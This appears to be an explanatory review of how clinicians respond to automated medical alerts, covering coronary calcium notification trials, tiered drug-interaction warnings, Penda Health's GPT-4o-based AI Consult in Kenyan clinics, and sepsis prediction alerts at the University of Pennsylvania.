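Two randomized trials tested the effect of notifying clinicians about coronary calcium on patients' old chest scans. In NOTIFY-1, researchers at Stanford ran a model on scans from 2014 to 2019 to find patients who had coronary calcium but no known arterial disease or earlier statin prescription. Half of these patients and their primary-care clinicians received a message with a picture of the patient's calcium and the guideline advice on statins. The other half and their clinicians received no message.

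The second trial, AI INFORM, took place at Mass General Brigham. In the conference poster *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians received an email and an alert in the record system. The researchers sent nothing to patients.

| | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Primary-care clinician and patient | Clinicians only |
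| Patients | 173 | 660 |
| Treatment counted | Statin prescription | Any cholesterol or other lipid drug started or stepped up |
| Treated by 6 months, with message | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| Treated by 6 months, without message | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| Treated by 12 months, with message | – | 62.8% |
| Treated by 12 months, without message | – | 19.1% |

These are large effects for a non-urgent warning. In NOTIFY-1, the difference was 44 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 32 to 56). In EAGLE, warnings about a possibly weak heart, a more urgent problem, raised the share of flagged patients who had a scan by only 11.5 points.

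One reason is that clinicians did so little without the messages. EAGLE's clinicians would have scanned many flagged patients anyway, whereas coronary calcium causes no symptoms until it is well advanced, and some of the Stanford scans had been on file for years. Responding was also easier, because starting a statin takes one prescription for a drug that primary-care clinicians use all the time.

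The researchers also removed many unsuitable cases before sending any messages. The model flagged 424 patients. The team checked their records and applied further exclusions, which left 194, and a radiologist confirmed calcium in 173 of those. Clinicians therefore received radiologist-verified warnings about patients who were probably eligible for a statin. Sending all 424 alerts automatically would have included patients for whom a statin was pointless or already under discussion, and clinicians might have learned to ignore the messages, as some did in EAGLE.

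According to Grant and colleagues, American guidance at the time called for discussing statins with patients who scored 100 or more, so some of the 48.8% without a prescription may have had that discussion and declined. The usual-care group gives a firmer figure for missed treatment. If the groups were alike, sending the message would have led to a statin within six months for about 44% of the usual-care patients.

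AI INFORM calls for more caution because it is a poster rather than a full article, and Nanox.AI, which makes the software, partly funded the study. The poster's chart shows that about 7% of each group were on treatment before the trial began. The later figures may include those patients, but this would barely change the difference between the groups. Cholesterol results support the main finding. LDL fell by an average of 17 mg/dL over a year in the message group and 4 mg/dL in the other group, so patients were evidently taking at least some of the drugs.

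Nine patients died in the message group and two in the usual-care group (p = 0.035). The poster does not explain this difference. Four of the nine deaths were from cardiovascular disease. Statins are an unlikely cause, and heart procedures, which could have done harm, did not increase. The poster compares 11 outcomes besides lipid treatment over the year. If these were independent and the messages affected none of them, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about one time in three. But ALERT also had more deaths in its message group, so larger trials should count deaths carefully.

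### How much did telling the patient add?

NOTIFY-1 notified both the clinician and the patient, so its results can't separate the effects of the two messages. The patient might have asked for a statin, or the clinician might have called the patient in. Patel and Williams note that patients in the message group had more primary-care visits, which is consistent with either explanation.

AI INFORM suggests that telling clinicians alone produces most of the effect. Its difference at six months was 32 percentage points, compared with 44 in NOTIFY-1. It would be a mistake to attribute the 12-point gap to informing patients, because the trials also differed in their hospitals, patients and definitions of treatment. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally effective programmes about one time in 12. By 12 months the difference in AI INFORM had also reached 44 points,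 so informing patients may mainly have led to earlier treatment.

In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) followed Japanese adults aged 60 or over with high blood pressure. For three months, participants used an Omron blood pressure monitor that also recorded a short ECG. If its algorithm detected possible atrial fibrillation, a phone app displayed the result and advised them to see a doctor. Only the participants received the alert, and nobody contacted them afterwards or sent reminders.

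Of the 1,700 people who received an alert, 399 (23.5%) reported going to a doctor because of it within three months, and 18 had started an anticoagulant by then. Among the 175 who gave a usable date, half took 28 days or longer to go.

Staying at home was often reasonable, because cardiologists who later read the tracings confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 220 of the 1,700 people who received alerts (about 13%). People seem to have weighed the evidence to some extent. Those who got alerts on two days in a row had about twice the odds of seeing a doctor, and those without palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of those with them.

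However, Kakei and colleagues calculate that 105 of the 220 people with real atrial fibrillation still had no diagnosis after a year. The true number may be lower, because 44 of the 220 did not return the 12-month questionnaire.

If the Stanford patients had responded to their messages at the Omron rate, and everyone who saw a doctor had been prescribed a statin, the patients' own initiative would explain at most about 23 of NOTIFY-1's 44 points, and the clinicians would have to account for the rest. This limit is rough. Patients had more reason to take the Stanford message seriously, because it included a picture and reported a finding that a radiologist had confirmed. Kakei and colleagues also cite studies of other heart monitors in which between 35% and 62% of people followed up. On the other hand, coronary calcium causes most people no symptoms, and the Omron participants had volunteered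 to monitor their hearts.

Later trials have not settled the question. Stanford's NOTIFY-PICTURE trial, with 202 participants, messaged each patient and a clinician at the same time, according to *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*, a copy of its registration on BiotechHunter. The clinician was the patient's cardiologist or, if they had none, their primary-care doctor. UCLA describes a new trial across several health systems that will also notify both patients and clinicians. To separate the effects of notifying each, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to four groups, in which the message goes to the clinician, the patient, both or neither.

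### Tracking recommendations at Northwestern

A message is easier to lose when nobody checks what happened to it. Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system with 11 hospitals, built software that looks for follow-up recommendations in radiology reports and tracks them. According to Northwestern's companion website for the project, the team's members came from radiology, primary care, nursing, patient safety and other departments.

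The software searches the text of the radiologist's report, not the scan, for recommendations such as another scan in six months for a spot on the lung. When it finds one, it sends the patient's doctor an alert with the report text within minutes. The doctor can then open a form with the relevant orders, set a reminder, or record that somebody has contacted the patient, according to Northwestern Medicine's *Deep-Learning Natural Language Processing Tool Identifies Radiology Findings*. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the system notifies both the patient and the clinician who ordered the scan, and tracks each follow-up to completion.

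The case stays open until somebody does the follow-up, so a doctor can leave it for six months without having to remember it.

The system went live in December 2020. Over the next 13 months it screened more than 570,000 imaging studies and flagged 5% of them for lung follow-up, about 70 a day, Radiology Business reports. About 90% of its flags were correct, so roughly seven a day were wrong across the health system. Northwestern has since applied it to growths on the adrenal glands. In one case, the doctor who had ordered the scan got the alert and referred the patient to a hormone specialist, all within three days. The doctor had to recognise that the finding needed a specialist, but did not have to know how to treat it.

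Most evidence that tracked cases get resolved comes from a different Northwestern system, in which radiologists flag findings by hand. Becker's Hospital Review's *Incidental findings protocol nets 99% resolution rate* reports that staff resolved over 99% of more than 25,000 such cases between 2015 and 2023, or about 2,800 a year. The text-reading software flagged lung findings at a rate of about 25,000 a year, and staff might not be able to resolve nearly all cases at nine times the volume.

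The text-reading approach also misses some coronary calcium, because it depends on the radiologist having written a recommendation, and many reports do not mention calcium at all. A model that reads the scan itself can find the cases it misses. Northwestern could in principle combine the two, with one program measuring the calcium and another tracking what happens next, but Northwestern Medicine's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Solve One of Health Care's Most Enduring Problems* lists findings in the liver, thyroid and ovaries as the planned additions.

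### The case against acting on every finding

The most basic objection to these messages is that nobody has shown they prevent heart attacks. NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM measured prescriptions, and both were too small and too short to measure cardiovascular events. According to Fleischmann's summary, a 2023 editorial by Garg and Brown, subtitled "data first", raised the same objection to calcium-based strategies in general and named two trials that might answer it.

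One of the two trials, CorCal, now has results. It compared people whose doctors used a calcium measurement to decide whether to prescribe statins with people whose doctors used ordinary risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The groups did not differ in major cardiovascular events, according to AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026). Fewer events occurred than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

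CorCal weakens the case for scanning people to look for calcium. It is less relevant to patients who have already been scanned, because both of its groups had their heart risk assessed in some way. When doctors don't act on an incidental finding, the patient often gets no assessment at all, as happened with most of the Dublin patients who had no cholesterol test. The result does suggest that a doctor who responds to the alert by checking ordinary risk factors may do as well for the patient as one who relies on the calcium score. American guidance has meanwhile moved towards acting on incidental findings. According to epocrates, the 2026 national cholesterol guideline supports using incidental calcium in treatment decisions.

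Further tests are another worry, since a false alarm on a stress test can lead to a more invasive procedure. In NOTIFY-1, 15.1% of patients in the message group had tests for coronary disease, compared with 2.3% in the other group, or about one extra patient tested for every eight messages. Patel and Williams say that the increase was mainly in stress tests, and that invasive angiograms, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries, did not increase. AI INFORM found no rise in non-invasive heart imaging (16.6% with messages and 16.9% without). Perhaps its patients did not ask for tests because they had not received a worrying picture of their own arteries, but the Boston clinicians were also already ordering far more tests than those in NOTIFY-1.

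The best evidence on anxiety comes from ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial that offered more than 43,000 people either a calcium scan or a conventional check of heart risk. Patel and Williams report that people with high calcium scores were slightly more anxious than the others, but not by enough to matter clinically. But those people had agreed to have their hearts checked, and the news may be harder for a patient who had not and is waiting to hear whether a scan shows cancer.

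Almost all the cost of an incidental finding comes from the follow-up, because the scan is already done. Patel and Williams put the number of chest CT scans in the United States at about 24.5 million in 2023. If 52% showed calcium, that would be nearly 13 million findings a year, before subtracting repeat scans and patients who already take a statin. Someone would have to check each finding, contact the patient and discuss a drug the patient may take for life. Ron Blankstein, one of the AI INFORM researchers, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that a person must still verify what the software has marked as calcium. No randomized trial has shown whether this follow-up is worth the money, although modelling studies suggest that checking for heart disease during lung-cancer screening could be.

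Hospitals could reduce the work by sending messages only about higher scores. In AI INFORM, 64% of patients were in the lowest category, so leaving them out would have removed nearly two-thirds of the messages. Those patients have the least to gain from a statin, and image blur is most likely to affect whether the software reports any calcium in their scans. A cut-off would still miss some people who go on to have a heart attack, because a low score does not rule out soft plaque.

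## Alerts labelled by severity: drug warnings and an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians mostly had to judge for themselves how serious the alerts described so far were. Some systems sort alerts into severity tiers for them, which may differ in colour, wording or how hard they are to dismiss. Hospitals were already using tiers for drug warnings in 2004, and in 2025 a chain of Kenyan clinics tested them with a language model. The Kenyan clinicians treat almost every kind of problem, so specialty would be unlikely to explain a weaker response to the milder alerts.

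### Drug warnings with and without tiers

Many prescribing systems warn a doctor who orders two drugs that interact, such as an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of a blood thinner. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compares 71,350 of these rule-based warnings at two American academic hospitals over a year from February 2004. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one varied how it displayed the warnings by severity.

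| Share of warnings that doctors heeded | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure does not measure doctors' judgement, because the hospital with tiers used a hard stop for the most severe warnings, which prevented doctors from ordering the two drugs together.

The moderate warnings are better evidence, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors heeded almost three times as many at the hospital with tiers, where moderate warnings still interrupted them but the mildest did not. A presentation slide on the same comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that fewer interruptions reduced alert fatigue. That is plausible, but the comparison was not randomized, and the hospitals may also have differed in their doctors, patients and ordering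 software.

Doctors at the hospital without tiers also heeded the most severe warnings more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they could evidently judge severity to some extent from the drugs involved.

Removing the milder warnings had a much smaller effect at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. Its system showed interaction, allergy and duplicate-drug warnings in the same pop-up, in the same type and colour. In January 2014 the hospital stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with only one warning, staff accepted 3.9% of interaction warnings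 after the change, up from 2.1%.

Staff may not have changed their behaviour. The hospital expected to remove about three-quarters of its interaction warnings. If staff had accepted 3.9% of the severe ones and 1.5% of the intermediate ones all along, the average before the change would have been 2.1%, the figure Knight and colleagues found. Acceptance of other warnings did not rise either, as it should have if fewer interruptions had made staff more attentive. It stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings.

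Staff at Bayview rejected about 96% of the warnings that a commercial database classed as severe, so they evidently disagreed with its classifications. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, there is no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. The experts behind those criteria agreed that severity should depend on the risks and benefits of giving the two drugs together. One argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative. This fits the threshold rule, because acting on a wrong alert does less harm when there is an easy alternative. But companies that sell these databases do not have the patient's details, so they grade a typical case.

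Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity interaction warnings than milder ones. They were especially likely to override a warning about a drug the patient had taken before. A doctor who has seen a patient tolerate a combination for a year has information that is not in the severity label.

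### Sicker patients and inaccurate alerts

An alert about a minor matter can concern a very sick patient, so the patient's severity is a separate question from the alert's. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, examined 102,887 drug alerts over 18 months in a Seoul emergency department. Triage nurses had graded each patient on a five-level scale. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and the rate rose at every step in between. (The article's discussion gives 63.5% for the least ill, but its own counts, 3,688 of 5,375 alerts, make 68.6%.)

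Doctors may take more care over drugs for very ill patients, or the alerts may fit those patients better. Minor injuries explain some of the pattern, since doctors overrode 86.4% of alerts for patients with cuts. But the difference remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the patient's complaint, the type of alert and the doctor's specialty.

Override rates varied little by specialty. Emergency doctors overrode 64.0% of alerts, internal medicine doctors 60.8%, surgical doctors 63.0% and the rest 65.5%. This is only weak evidence about whether responsibility affects how doctors respond, because they were prescribing for patients they were treating themselves.

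Yoo and colleagues did not judge whether the alerts were appropriate. Park and colleagues later reviewed often-overridden kinds of alert in the same department and found that only 7.3% were clinically appropriate. By the computer log, 7.7% of the alerts after which doctors changed the order were appropriate, compared with 7.0% of those they overrode, so a changed order was not a sign that the alert had been appropriate.

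*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reported a similar figure in a different setting, with one alert in eleven justifying action before the patient's next regular visit. In many of the other cases, clinicians were already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant.

A severity tier does not solve this problem if it grades only how bad the harm would be, because the threshold rule also depends on the probability that the alert is right. If that probability is 7.3%, acting is worthwhile only if the benefit of heeding a right alert is at least about 13 times the loss from heeding a wrong one. A severe interaction might meet that standard even if a moderate one might not, but a doctor can't tell from the word "severe" how often such alerts are right.

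### How AI Consult grades a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then practise under supervision for a year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes for errors while the patient is still in the clinic.

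Clinicians had to request advice from the first version, released in February 2024. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow advice that was correct and practical. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that include Kenyan guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of each grade. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

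| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | A diagnosis of strep throat that fits the symptoms and a positive test |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or leave | Notes on a baby with diarrhoea that omit how often it occurs |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | An antibiotic for a child whose diarrhoea does not call for one |

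A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the decision unchanged. If the clinician changes the notes, the software checks them again and may return a different colour.

Penda used red alerts even for some problems that were not likely to cause harm within minutes or hours. In one published example, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old but left out the anaemia that a blood test had shown. AI Consult returned a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Such anaemia can often wait some days for treatment, but it would be easy to overlook once the child had gone home. Korom and colleagues chose the example, so it shows that a red alert can lead a clinician to correct a less urgent omission, but not how often this happens.

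### What changed in the clinics

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study covered 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. For those without, the software recorded the colours in the background but displayed nothing. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the counts for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

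A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for clinically meaningful errors. The raters did not know about the tool or which group a visit belonged to. Penda treated February as a month for getting used to the tool, and the main results start from March 1.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided, main period |
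|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 14 |

These are relative reductions, and many errors remained. The figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%.

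The raters could judge only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, especially for history and examination, where the reduction in errors was largest. Fuller notes are less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool were less likely to prescribe the wrong drug. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

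Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda obtained answers from fewer than four in ten patients. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The company also selected the physicians who rated the visits, but they did not know which visits involved the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it deliberately. Still, OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result and helped decide how to present it.

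### Visits that ended with a red alert

Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the notes returned red. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group was supposed to see the alerts. By the end, it had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with the tool but remained at about 40% among the others.

The poor start does not show that clinicians were dismissing pop-ups, because red alerts did not always appear reliably in the early weeks and the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Staff who watched clinicians also found that some wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, when an alert about the prescription was awkward to act on. Penda coached them to type during the visit.

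Managers then began telling clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how these compared with their colleagues' rates. A respected clinician at each site coached the others every week, and Penda publicly recognized those who used the tool well. All of this happened within a few weeks, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed.

Once managers reward a number, clinicians may find ways to improve it without improving care, for example by rewording a note until the red disappears. The independent ratings are somewhat reassuring, because the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the main period, although the confidence intervals overlap. Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid some common mistakes. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the notes returned red fell from 45% to 35%, while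 it stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

The left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero among the clinicians who resolved red alerts most reliably. But among those with the highest rates, it began to rise again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that some of these clinicians had disengaged from the tool.

The left-in-red rate is closer to an override rate than to a rate of under-response, because some red alerts were wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert about diagnosis. In many of the other visits, clinicians may have been right to leave the alert red.

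An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first month, after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software recorded red alerts about the heart and lungs without showing them to the clinician. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no cases of harm caused by the tool's advice, but they reviewed only the 12 incidents that staff had reported.

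### The yellow alerts

The main results do not include how often clinicians opened a yellow alert or acted on one, which is the most important gap for anyone asking about less serious warnings. Penda's software could presumably have recorded each click on the bell. Korom and colleagues report how often raters found an error in visits that ended with each colour, but they combine visits with and without the tool.

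| Part of the notes | Ended in red | Ended in yellow | Ended in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative for three of the four parts, but not for the choice of tests, where errors were about equally common under all three colours.

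More than half of visits that ended in yellow for treatment contained a treatment error. Judging from the widths of the published confidence intervals, about 1,800 of some 2,850 rated visits ended in yellow for treatment and about 550 in red. On those estimates, roughly 970 treatment errors occurred in yellow visits and 370 in red ones. The error that the rater found was not necessarily the one in the alert, so opening every yellow alert would not have prevented all 970. Still, a clinic whose staff dealt perfectly with red alerts but ignored yellow ones would leave most of its treatment errors uncorrected.

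Weak evidence suggests that something besides the red pop-ups helped. In visits with at least one red alert about treatment, clinicians with the tool made 18.0% fewer treatment errors than those without it, compared with 12.7% fewer across all visits. If the tool had made no difference in the other visits, about 70% of all treatment errors would have had to occur in visits with a red alert. Only about a quarter occurred in visits that ended with a red alert. The share for visits with a red alert at any point would be higher, but probably not 70%. Clinicians may have acted on yellow alerts, applied what they had learned from earlier red ones, or just written fuller notes. The confidence intervals are wide (9.4% to 25.9% for visits with a red alert), so the pattern could also be due to chance.

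### Whether a red tier makes yellow easier to ignore

Penda's first design had only red pop-ups. In testing, the team found many moderate problems that were worth raising but did not justify an interruption, so it added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

The team also made red alerts rarer. Early versions showed them when details of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues considered many of these requests for more detail reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians wrote notes. Some problems were therefore not marked red because they were too much work to fix, rather than because they were harmless, and clinicians can't tell which reason applied from the colour alone.

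Reliable red alerts give clinicians a reason to neglect the bell. If an alert opens by itself for every dangerous problem, the alerts behind the bell can presumably wait, and a clinician with a full waiting room may never come back to them. One of the Australian doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly about alerts with a "not now" button. Penda's incentives may also have encouraged clinicians to neglect the bell, because managers coached and ranked them on red alerts alone, and a clinician who turned a red alert into a yellow one had met the target.

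The American drug warnings are some evidence against this worry, because doctors at the hospital with tiers heeded more of the moderate warnings. But those warnings interrupted the doctor, whereas Penda's yellow alerts did not, which made them more like the icon that Vanderbilt's neurologists rarely acted on. Clinicians may heed more moderate alerts when tiers keep trivial ones from competing for their attention, but fewer when tiers make the moderate alerts less visible.

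Making every yellow alert a pop-up would lead clinicians to fix more treatment errors only if they kept responding to enough of the pop-ups. Suppose that 1,000 visits have the same mix of final colours as the rated visits, and that clinicians who respond to an alert always fix the treatment error. About 130 errors would be in red visits and 340 in yellow ones. If clinicians respond to half of the red alerts and a tenth of the yellow ones, they fix about 100 errors. If both colours were pop-ups, they would fix more than that as long as they responded to at least 21% of the pop-ups. But they would see about 820 pop-ups about treatment instead of 190, and nearly half of the extra ones would have no error to fix. Nobody has measured whether their response rate would stay above 21%. Penda could find out by automatically opening a random sample of yellow alerts and comparing what clinicians did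 with those and with the ones left behind the bell.

Another proposal is to display each alert according to how the doctor is likely to respond. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a model on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The model used details such as the drug, the diagnosis, the department and the individual doctor to predict whether the doctor would accept the alert. In tests, it ranked an accepted alert above a rejected one about 94% of the time. Poly and colleagues suggest hiding alerts the doctor would probably reject, or showing them without interrupting the doctor, and emailing the doctor a weekly report of them.

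This would reduce interruptions, but the model predicts whether a doctor will accept an alert, not whether the alert is correct. If neurologists had habitually dismissed correct warnings about problems they saw as somebody else's responsibility, the software would learn to stop showing them those warnings. The override rate would then fall while patients' care stayed the same or got worse.

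## Sepsis predictions about patients who still look well

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It can kill within hours, and almost any hospital team may have to treat it, so doctors and nurses have little reason to see a sepsis alert as another specialty's responsibility. They have still often not responded strongly to these alerts, which suggests that low urgency and unclear responsibility aren't the only reasons clinicians neglect alerts. One other reason is that a prediction can arrive before the patient shows visible signs of sepsis.

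### Earlier alerts are harder to confirm

About 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year and up to 270,000 die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Treatment usually means antibiotics, intravenous fluids and blood pressure support, and speed seems to matter. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* cites research on septic shock, the most dangerous stage. In that research, 79.9% of patients treated within an hour of diagnosis survived, and mortality was 7.6% higher for each hour of delay.

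Those patients were already in shock, so the figures do not show how much an hour matters for someone who may fall ill tomorrow. Doctors also have less evidence about such a patient. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, point out that clinicians have to judge both whether the patient has sepsis now and whether it will develop in the next few hours. A blood culture, which they call the gold standard test, takes at least eight hours.

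Accuracy figures do not measure this difficulty. *Early Warning Systems* (2019) compares four imaginary alerts that are each right half the time. One fires on average 35 minutes after "clinical time zero", roughly the moment when sepsis becomes recognizable, and another fires 60 minutes before it. The other two fire 1.3 days late. In one of these, 70% of the patients with sepsis are still undiagnosed, so even a late alert could help them. In the other, doctors have already found and treated every case, so the alert adds nothing. The alert that fires an hour early could help most, but it is the only one that clinicians would have to act on before they can confirm sepsis.

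### Two alerts at the University of Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals introduced one sepsis alert in 2012 and another in 2016. *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System* (Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2012 alert, which used a fixed rule. Software monitored temperature, heart rate, breathing, white blood cells, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It sent an alert when at least four of the six were abnormal at once.

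The alert went to the doctor covering the patient, usually one in the first year of training, to the bedside nurse, and to a coordinator from the hospital's emergency response team. All three had to examine the patient within 30 minutes, and over 90% of the time they did. In almost half of the cases they found no critical illness. In over a third they thought the patient had sepsis, but more than 90% of those times they said they had already known. The alert therefore revealed unsuspected sepsis in no more than about one case in 25. (A later Pennsylvania article says that teams had already strongly suspected sepsis in more than half of cases.)

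*A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) describes the model behind the 2016 alert. The team trained it on 162,212 past hospital stays, 950 of which met their strict definition of severe sepsis. The model combined many decision trees and used 587 pieces of information about each patient, including changes in laboratory results and vital signs over the past day. To limit alert fatigue, the team set the cut-off to produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. At that cut-off, the model caught 26% of cases, and 29% of its alerts were correct.

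Among patients who developed severe sepsis or septic shock, the 2016 alert came a median of 5 hours 25 minutes before onset. A quarter of the alerts came less than 45 minutes ahead, and another quarter came more than 45 hours ahead. Staff in the same three roles received the alert, and the hospital again asked them to assess the patient at the bedside.

For both alerts, researchers compared patients flagged while the software ran silently with patients flagged after it went live.

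| Flagged patients | 2012 rule, silent | 2012 rule, live | 2016 model, silent | 2016 model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 595 | 545 | 1,540 | 2,137 |
| Lactate test within 3 hours | 10% | 23% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Intravenous fluids within 3 hours | 15% | 26% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| Any antibiotic within 3 hours | 13% | 23% | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| Blood cultures within 3 hours | 11% | 18% | 14.0% | 15.7% |
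| Moved to intensive care within 6 hours | 7% | 10% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Died in hospital | 9% | 8% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

After the 2012 alert, doctors ordered far more tests and treatment. After the 2016 alert, they ordered slightly more lactate tests and fluids but did not order more antibiotics. Neither alert produced a statistically significant fall in deaths.

Orders are only part of the response. About 26% of flagged patients eventually went to intensive care whether the 2016 model was silent or live, but the median wait for those who went fell from 16 hours to 8 with the alert. The drop came mainly from patients whom doctors had not already suspected of having sepsis, whose median wait fell from 24 hours to 8. The share who moved within six hours rose by about three percentage points after each alert. Giannini and colleagues report that the 2016 rise was not significant (p = 0.14), although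 a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.007.

Early warnings may not be the reason for the weaker response in 2016. The comparisons were about four years apart, and one of the three hospitals dropped out of the later one because it was changing its record system. By 2016, doctors were also giving fluids and antibiotics to more of the flagged patients even when no alert was sent, which left less room for improvement. In 2012, the coordinator had to record whether everyone had come and whether care had changed, which may have encouraged teams to act.

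### What doctors and nurses thought of them

Guidi, Clark and colleagues surveyed staff for six weeks, starting a month after the 2012 alert went live (*Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*, 2015). Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues did the same five months after the 2016 alert went live (*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, 2019). "Prescribers" in the table are doctors and other staff who can order treatment.

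| | 2012 rule | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts during the survey | 247 | 362 |
| Prescribers who answered | 127 (51%) | 107 (30%) |
| Nurses who answered | 105 (43%) | 180 (50%) |
| Prescribers who found the alert helpful | 33% | 16% |
| Nurses who found the alert helpful | 40% | 42% |
| Prescribers who said it changed care | 44% | 9% |
| Nurses who said it changed care | 56% | 30% |

Prescribers' opinion of the alert fell by half, but nurses' opinion hardly changed. The drop among prescribers was probably not due to chance, but only 30% of them responded in 2016, and annoyed prescribers may have been the most likely to reply.

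Prescribers may have disliked the 2016 alert because it repeated what they already thought. When it fired, 40% of them believed the patient had sepsis, compared with 13% of nurses. Only 13% of prescribers and 24% of nurses found anything new when they examined the patient. A conference version of the survey, *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, adds that staff who found the alert unhelpful complained of irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about. Those who liked it mentioned better communication within the team and more frequent monitoring.

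The conference version also reports that the share of prescribers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. A prediction might well look better once the patient has become ill, but the rise may only reflect who replied, because 83 prescribers answered the earlier survey and 30 answered the later one.

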